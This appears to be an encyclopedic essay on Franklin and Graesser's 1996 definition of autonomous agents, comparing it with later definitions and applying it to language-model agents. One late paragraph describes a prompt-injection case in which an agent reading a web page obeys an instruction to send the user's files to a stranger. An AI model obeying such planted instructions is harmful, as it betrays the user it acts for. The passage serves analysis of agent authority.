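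The tree also uses a different criterion at each level. The top level mostly divides agents by what they are made of, the next by where they operate, and the lowest by what they are for, except that viruses are a type of program and not a purpose. As a result, some agents fit in two places. Franklin and Graesser's example of an entertainment agent is Julia, a program that wandered around a multi-user online game and chatted with the players. But Petrie notes that Julia also mapped a maze and passed on messages, which are tasks.

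Franklin and Graesser suggest subdividing software agents by asking in turn whether an agent has central or distributed control, whether it plans, whether it learns, whether it is mobile and whether it communicates. These five questions produce a tree with 32 end points. Asking them in a different order would change the groups along the way but not the end points, so the choice of order doesn't reflect anything about the agents. Biologists have a reason to prefer a tree, because its branches record how species descended from common ancestors, but agents have no such shared ancestry.

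Franklin and Graesser recognise that they are classifying agents by sets of features, and compare this to mathematics. Mathematicians define a topological space, then define compact spaces and Hausdorff spaces as topological spaces with extra properties, and prove theorems about spaces that are both. Likewise, once we have defined an autonomous agent, we can speak of planning agents, mobile agents or mobile planning agents, as long as we define each added property.

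Classifying agents by their features is the better of the two schemes because it doesn't force Julia into a single category. It also covers agents that a fixed hierarchy leaves out. José Brustoloni had divided agents into regulation agents, which react to each input and always know what to do; planning agents; and adaptive agents, which both plan and learn. An agent that learns but doesn't plan fits none of these categories, but the feature scheme can classify it as a learning, non-planning agent.

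Franklin and Graesser translate several definitions they had surveyed into features. A Wooldridge and Jennings agent becomes a communicative agent. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required agents to reason about what to do, so her agent becomes a reasoning agent. Some translations lose a lot. Apple's KidSim agent and IBM's agent both become "task-specific" agents, which drops IBM's requirement that an agent act on someone's behalf. That requirement could easily have been a feature, but it is missing from the table of nine features, as are "reasoning" and "task-specific". The 32 combinations are therefore only a sample of the classes that the method can produce.

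### Subagents and groups of agents

Agents can also have other agents as parts. Franklin and Graesser's main example is Sumpy, the file-maintenance program from Franklin's group. *Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes how Song built it with a subsumption architecture, a layered design that the roboticist Rodney Brooks had also used for Herbert. Each of Sumpy's layers handles one job, and a programmer can add another job without modifying the existing layers. One layer uses fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth instead of only true or false, and another lets Sumpy run only when the processor is mostly idle.

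Franklin and Graesser name Sumpy's four layers Wanderer, Compressor, Back-Up and Sleepy. Each can sense and act by issuing Unix commands. Each also has a simple agenda, runs continuously and affects what it will sense next. When Wanderer moves to another directory, for example, the next listing shows different files. Each layer therefore meets the definition of an autonomous agent and is a subagent of Sumpy. This makes Sumpy both a single agent and a system of several agents. An ordinary subroutine would not be a subagent, for the same reasons that the payroll program is not an agent.

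Franklin and Graesser consider Wanderer autonomous even though Compressor can suppress its actions. They say a person in jail or in a lift is likewise still autonomous, despite having lost some freedom of movement. The comparison works if Wanderer goes on selecting actions that Compressor then blocks. It would be much less convincing if Compressor could also change what Wanderer was trying to do.

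Layers aren't always subagents. In some designs, only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts, with information passing up through the layers between them. No layer can both sense and act on the environment, so Franklin and Graesser think the system is unlikely to divide into agents. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* explains intelligence as the work of many "mental agents", each doing something simple that requires no thought. Franklin and Graesser suspect that some, if not many, of these agents fail their definition.

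A group of agents is not always an agent itself. Suppose several people each have a scheduling program, and the programs work together to find a time for a meeting. The programs share a goal, and the group behaves intelligently. But the programs disperse once they have set a time and may never form the same group again. Because the group lacks persistence, Franklin and Graesser classify it as a society of agents and not as a single agent.

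This reason seems incomplete, because the same schedulers might meet every Monday for years. Franklin and Graesser consider the similar case of treating all the schedulers at a site as one permanent agent, and answer that this would stretch the notions of sensing, acting and having an agenda. Yet Sumpy also senses and acts only through its parts. A clearer difference is that all of Sumpy's parts help maintain one file system, whereas each scheduler serves a different person, and those people may want different times. The definition doesn't specify how closely a system's parts must work together, and Franklin and Graesser end by appealing to what is useful in communicating about agents.

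Petrie's test would give different results for both examples. Schedulers that exchange proposals until they agree on a time are close to the communities he had in mind, if they share a protocol and can message one another unprompted. Sumpy works alone and its parts hardly communicate, so it would not be a typed-message agent.

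## Later definitions of AI agents

Later authors have quoted Franklin and Graesser's definition, built on it, or cited the paper as one item in a long list. The paper's thousands of citations include all three uses, so they don't show how many people use its definition. Of the authors already discussed, Luck and d'Inverno built on it, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues quoted it as part of a criticism.

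Much recent writing on agents concerns language-model agents, in which a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) repeatedly chooses actions. These are usually calls to software tools, such as a search engine.

### Quotations and citations

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) quote the whole 1996 definition as an epigraph to the introduction of *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*. Their framework has four modules: a memory, a planner, a profile that gives the agent a role, and an action module that turns decisions into outputs. They contrast agents with question answering because an agent has to fill a role and learn from its environment.

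Franklin and Graesser treated learning and planning as optional. A profile such as "you are an outgoing person" resembles character, another of their optional properties. A thermostat satisfies their definition with no profile or planner, so the definition quoted in the epigraph covers far more than the framework does. The epigraph links the new systems to an older research tradition, but the framework's four modules don't depend on it.

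*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites Franklin and Graesser's paper, along with later work by Jennings and Wooldridge, to support its description of an AI agent as a computational entity that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts "to pursue designated objectives". Franklin and Graesser's definition supports the parts about perceiving and acting, but it refers to the agent's own agenda, not to designated objectives. That phrase is closer to the "design objectives" in Wooldridge's textbook definition.

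*Beyond Message Passing* is closer to Petrie's interests than to Franklin and Graesser's. Yuan and colleagues compare 18 protocols for communication between agents and find that most handle the delivery and format of messages well but do little to check that both sides understand them the same way. A human travel agent who is asked for a flight to Springfield will ask which Springfield, but the protocols have no built-in mechanism for this. KQML, the protocol Petrie relied on, addressed meaning more fully, but Yuan and colleagues consider such systems too rigid for open-ended use.

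*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) lists Franklin and Graesser's paper in a footnote among computer-science treatments of artificial agents. Kolt writes that many of these treatments show the influence of economic theories of rational agency, but that hardly describes Franklin and Graesser, who started from animals, robots and artificial life. Kolt's own analysis draws on economics and on the law of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. Franklin and Graesser deliberately set aside this sense of "agent".

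Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any platform, when it must report back or ask for consent, whether it can pass work to other agents, and who is liable if it causes harm. The 1996 definition can't help settle these questions because it leaves out the person who gives an agent its task. That person is now central to how companies describe their products. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that OpenAI calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf".

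### Four newer definitions

The complaint that "agent" has no agreed definition has returned. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) compares two papers from the same conference. The agents in one are language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while those in the other learn by trial and error to play hide-and-seek and find treasure. Bent cites Franklin and Graesser once, among nine works that illustrate how widely the term spread in the 1990s.

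Bent proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and maintain some representation of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Three other recent works offer definitions of their own:

- Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define AI agents as software systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments".
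- Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent by its goal, its memory, the observations and actions available to it, and a "policy generator" that works out what to do while the system is running.
- Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a system that perceives, keeps track of state, reasons, acts and adapts to feedback in order to achieve a task objective.

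Compared with the 1996 definition, they require the following:

| 1996 clause | Bent | Mitchell and colleagues | Foster | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses and acts on its environment | Yes, with lasting effects | Mentions only the environment | Yes | Yes |
| Over time | State persists between interactions | Not mentioned | Memory persists across interactions | A sustained loop |
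| Own agenda | Goals, from any source | Not mentioned | Goals, often from someone else | A task objective |
| Actions affect later sensing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not a separate requirement | Yes, and behaviour must adapt |
| Additions | Planning; a representation of the environment | Planning; an unpredictable environment | Working out new courses of action while running | Reasoning; keeping track of state |

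These similarities aren't evidence that the later definitions derive from Franklin and Graesser's. Bent derives the three requirements from Russell and Norvig and from two works from 2023. Mitchell and colleagues reprint a long list of earlier definitions, including Wooldridge and Jennings's, but leave out Franklin and Graesser's. Foster doesn't cite the 1996 paper. Guo and colleagues credit Wooldridge and Jennings with the idea of a system that perceives and acts in pursuit of goals.

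None of the four requires an agent's goals to be its own. Bent explicitly accepts goals that someone else specifies, and Foster writes of an agent pursuing "goals it has been given". Omitting this requirement avoids the problem that George's agent caused for Franklin and Graesser, but the requirement was supposed to be what made an agent autonomous.

Foster's slogan, "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal", makes nearly the same distinction as Franklin and Graesser's title, but draws the line differently. One of Foster's examples is a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the actual state of a computer cluster with the desired state and corrects any difference. Franklin and Graesser would presumably call it an autonomous agent, since it works much like a thermostat. Foster doesn't, because a developer fixed its responses in advance. By the same reasoning, a thermostat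 is not an agent, and neither is a spell checker that watches the user type if it only follows fixed rules.

Foster defines an agent by where its behaviour comes from, whereas Franklin and Graesser define one by how it interacts with its surroundings. Foster's criterion suits engineers who need to know whether they can inspect a system's behaviour before they deploy it. As Foster acknowledges, the criterion is a matter of degree, with fixed procedures at one end, language-model agents at the other and planners in between. Planning software on a spacecraft was already generating new plans a quarter of a century ago, though engineers had to give it an explicit model of what its actions would do.

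Leaving out the feedback condition also changes which programs count as agents. A program might read weather forecasts, plan several days of routes for gritting lorries and send the drivers instructions, but never find out what they did. It affects the roads, revises its plans and keeps track of the weather, so it seems to meet Bent's requirements. But it fails Franklin and Graesser's definition because gritting a road doesn't change the weather it tracks. Guo and colleagues would exclude it too, and they go further than the 1996 definition by also requiring an agent to change what it does in response to feedback.

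Bent's three requirements don't fully explain Bent's verdicts. Bent rules out static expert systems partly because they can't learn, but learning isn't one of the requirements. Petrie had asked how to tell that an expert system wasn't autonomous, and Bent's answer would work only if learning were required.

### Degrees of agency and ways to measure them

Bent grades any system that meets the minimum requirements as threshold, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Temporal coherence differs from Franklin and Graesser's temporal continuity, which only requires a system to run continuously. A thermostat can do that for years while storing almost no information. A robot vacuum cleaner gets an intermediate grade for temporal coherence because it stores maps and a cleaning history.

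Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on a single scale by how much control people hand over to a model. At the lowest level, the program only prints the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between two paths through the program; at the third, it selects a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and that nobody should develop systems at the top level, which they call fully autonomous.

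This differs from autonomy in Franklin and Graesser's sense. The example code for the top level creates a program in response to a user's request and then runs it. A system could do that once and stop, so it could be "fully autonomous" without temporal continuity. An ordinary thermostat counts as autonomous for Franklin and Graesser but contains no model that could take control.

Lassiter and Bent collect measurements for each of Bent's five dimensions. One measure of autonomy is the human intervention rate, or how often a supervisor has to step in. For goal-directed behaviour, they include a "volition" scale that runs from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that sustains self-directed activity across contexts. This comes closer than anything in the 1996 paper to the objective test of autonomy that Petrie wanted. However, someone still has to judge whether a plan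 shows initiative or is just a step towards doing what the prompt asked.

Many of the measurements also assume that an agent has a task to finish. One of them, the loop rate, is meant to detect agents that are stuck:

loop rate = 1 − (number of different states visited ÷ number of steps)

The thermostat in the earlier worked example passes through nine different combinations of temperature and heater setting in nine steps, and then repeats them. Its loop rate is 0 after one cycle, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten, so it looks increasingly stuck even though it is working correctly. Franklin and Graesser's examples include many agents of this kind, whose drives are to keep something going rather than to finish a task. The loop rate is much better suited to agents that have a task to finish, such as a language-model agent asked to book a flight.

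### Applying the 1996 definition to language models

Franklin and Graesser wrote long before the following systems existed, so the verdicts here are applications of their wording and not their own.

Suppose a program sends a language model one question and prints the answer. The model stops after responding until someone calls it again, so it lacks temporal continuity and is not an autonomous agent. It does produce its answer one word or part of a word at a time, reading back what it has written before adding more, but it is more natural to treat the unfinished answer as working memory than as part of the model's environment. If the unfinished answer were part of its environment, the model would be sensing the effects of its own actions hundreds of times.

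A chatbot that waits for each message is a less clear case. Its replies influence what the user types next, so it meets the causal reading of the feedback condition if the user is part of its environment. Bent excludes basic chatbots because they lack a meaningful effect on their environment, but Franklin and Graesser don't require the effect to last. Temporal continuity is again the difficulty, because the model does nothing between messages, like the payroll program between runs. Sumpy, by contrast, can put itself to sleep and still count as running.

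But Virtual Mattie also depends on incoming messages, and Franklin treats it as an agent. Perhaps the difference is that Virtual Mattie keeps running while it waits. An engineer could build a chat the same way, with a program that stays in memory and listens for the next message, or could start a new program for every message and reload the conversation. Users would see no difference. Foster accepts that an agent may be "running" when it is only keeping its state and waiting for an opportunity to act, but the 1996 definition doesn't settle the question. It is also doubtful that the chat has its own agenda, since the user chooses every topic, much as George chooses every task. The chat therefore belongs on the fuzzy boundary of the definition.

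A tool-using loop fits the definition much better. For example, a model fixing a bug might edit a file, run the program's tests, read the errors and edit the file again until the tests pass. The loop may last only a few minutes, but the definition sets no minimum duration. The loop meets the feedback condition because each edit can change the next test result. A payroll run may be just as short, but it normally doesn't meet that condition, because paying one employee doesn't change the next employee's record. The loop even meets the purposive reading, because the model edits the file in order to get a different result.

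Guo and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that supplies observations, carries out actions, stores state and checks results. The agent is the whole loop, not the model alone. Without the harness, the model only answers single calls.

The loop clearly meets every part of the definition except "own agenda," which is in doubt because the user supplies the goal and the model works out only the subgoals. If George's agent has its own agenda, then so does the loop, which makes it an autonomous agent. The loop doesn't qualify if "own" means that a system must generate its top-level goals.

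Under the generous reading, the definition doesn't distinguish an agent that helps its user from one that helps a stranger at the user's expense. For example, an agent might read a web page containing an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and obey. Foster points out that such agents interpret outside content with the same machinery they use for their users' instructions. An agent with a drive to follow instructions would therefore be pursuing its "own agenda" in both cases. Foster distinguishes them by authority, which belongs to the relationship between an agent and the person it acts for and is not part of the definition of an agent.

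Suppose a scheduler starts a tool-using loop every morning to sort someone's inbox, and the loop stops when it has finished. Each run could qualify as an agent for the same reasons as the bug-fixing loop. Whether the runs together make up one lasting agent depends on whether we count the scheduler as part of it. If we don't, something else has to start the program each day, as with payroll, and the runs are a series of short-lived agents. If we do, the system never stops, and its wait between runs is like Sumpy's sleep.

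Bent and Foster would give memory more weight, since they require something to persist between interactions. Wang and colleagues compare the text in a model's current input to human short-term memory and an external store to long-term memory. Our inbox sorter could lose both kinds of memory every night and still satisfy Franklin and Graesser's definition. Each run would find the folders that earlier runs created, so the sorter's actions would affect what it senses later even if it had no record of them.

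A language model that controls a robot would be a robotic agent in the 1996 tree. It is partly software, but so are other robots. A system that uses the same loop to order a replacement part online and then fit it with a mechanical arm is harder to classify because, like Julia, it would fit in two places in the tree.
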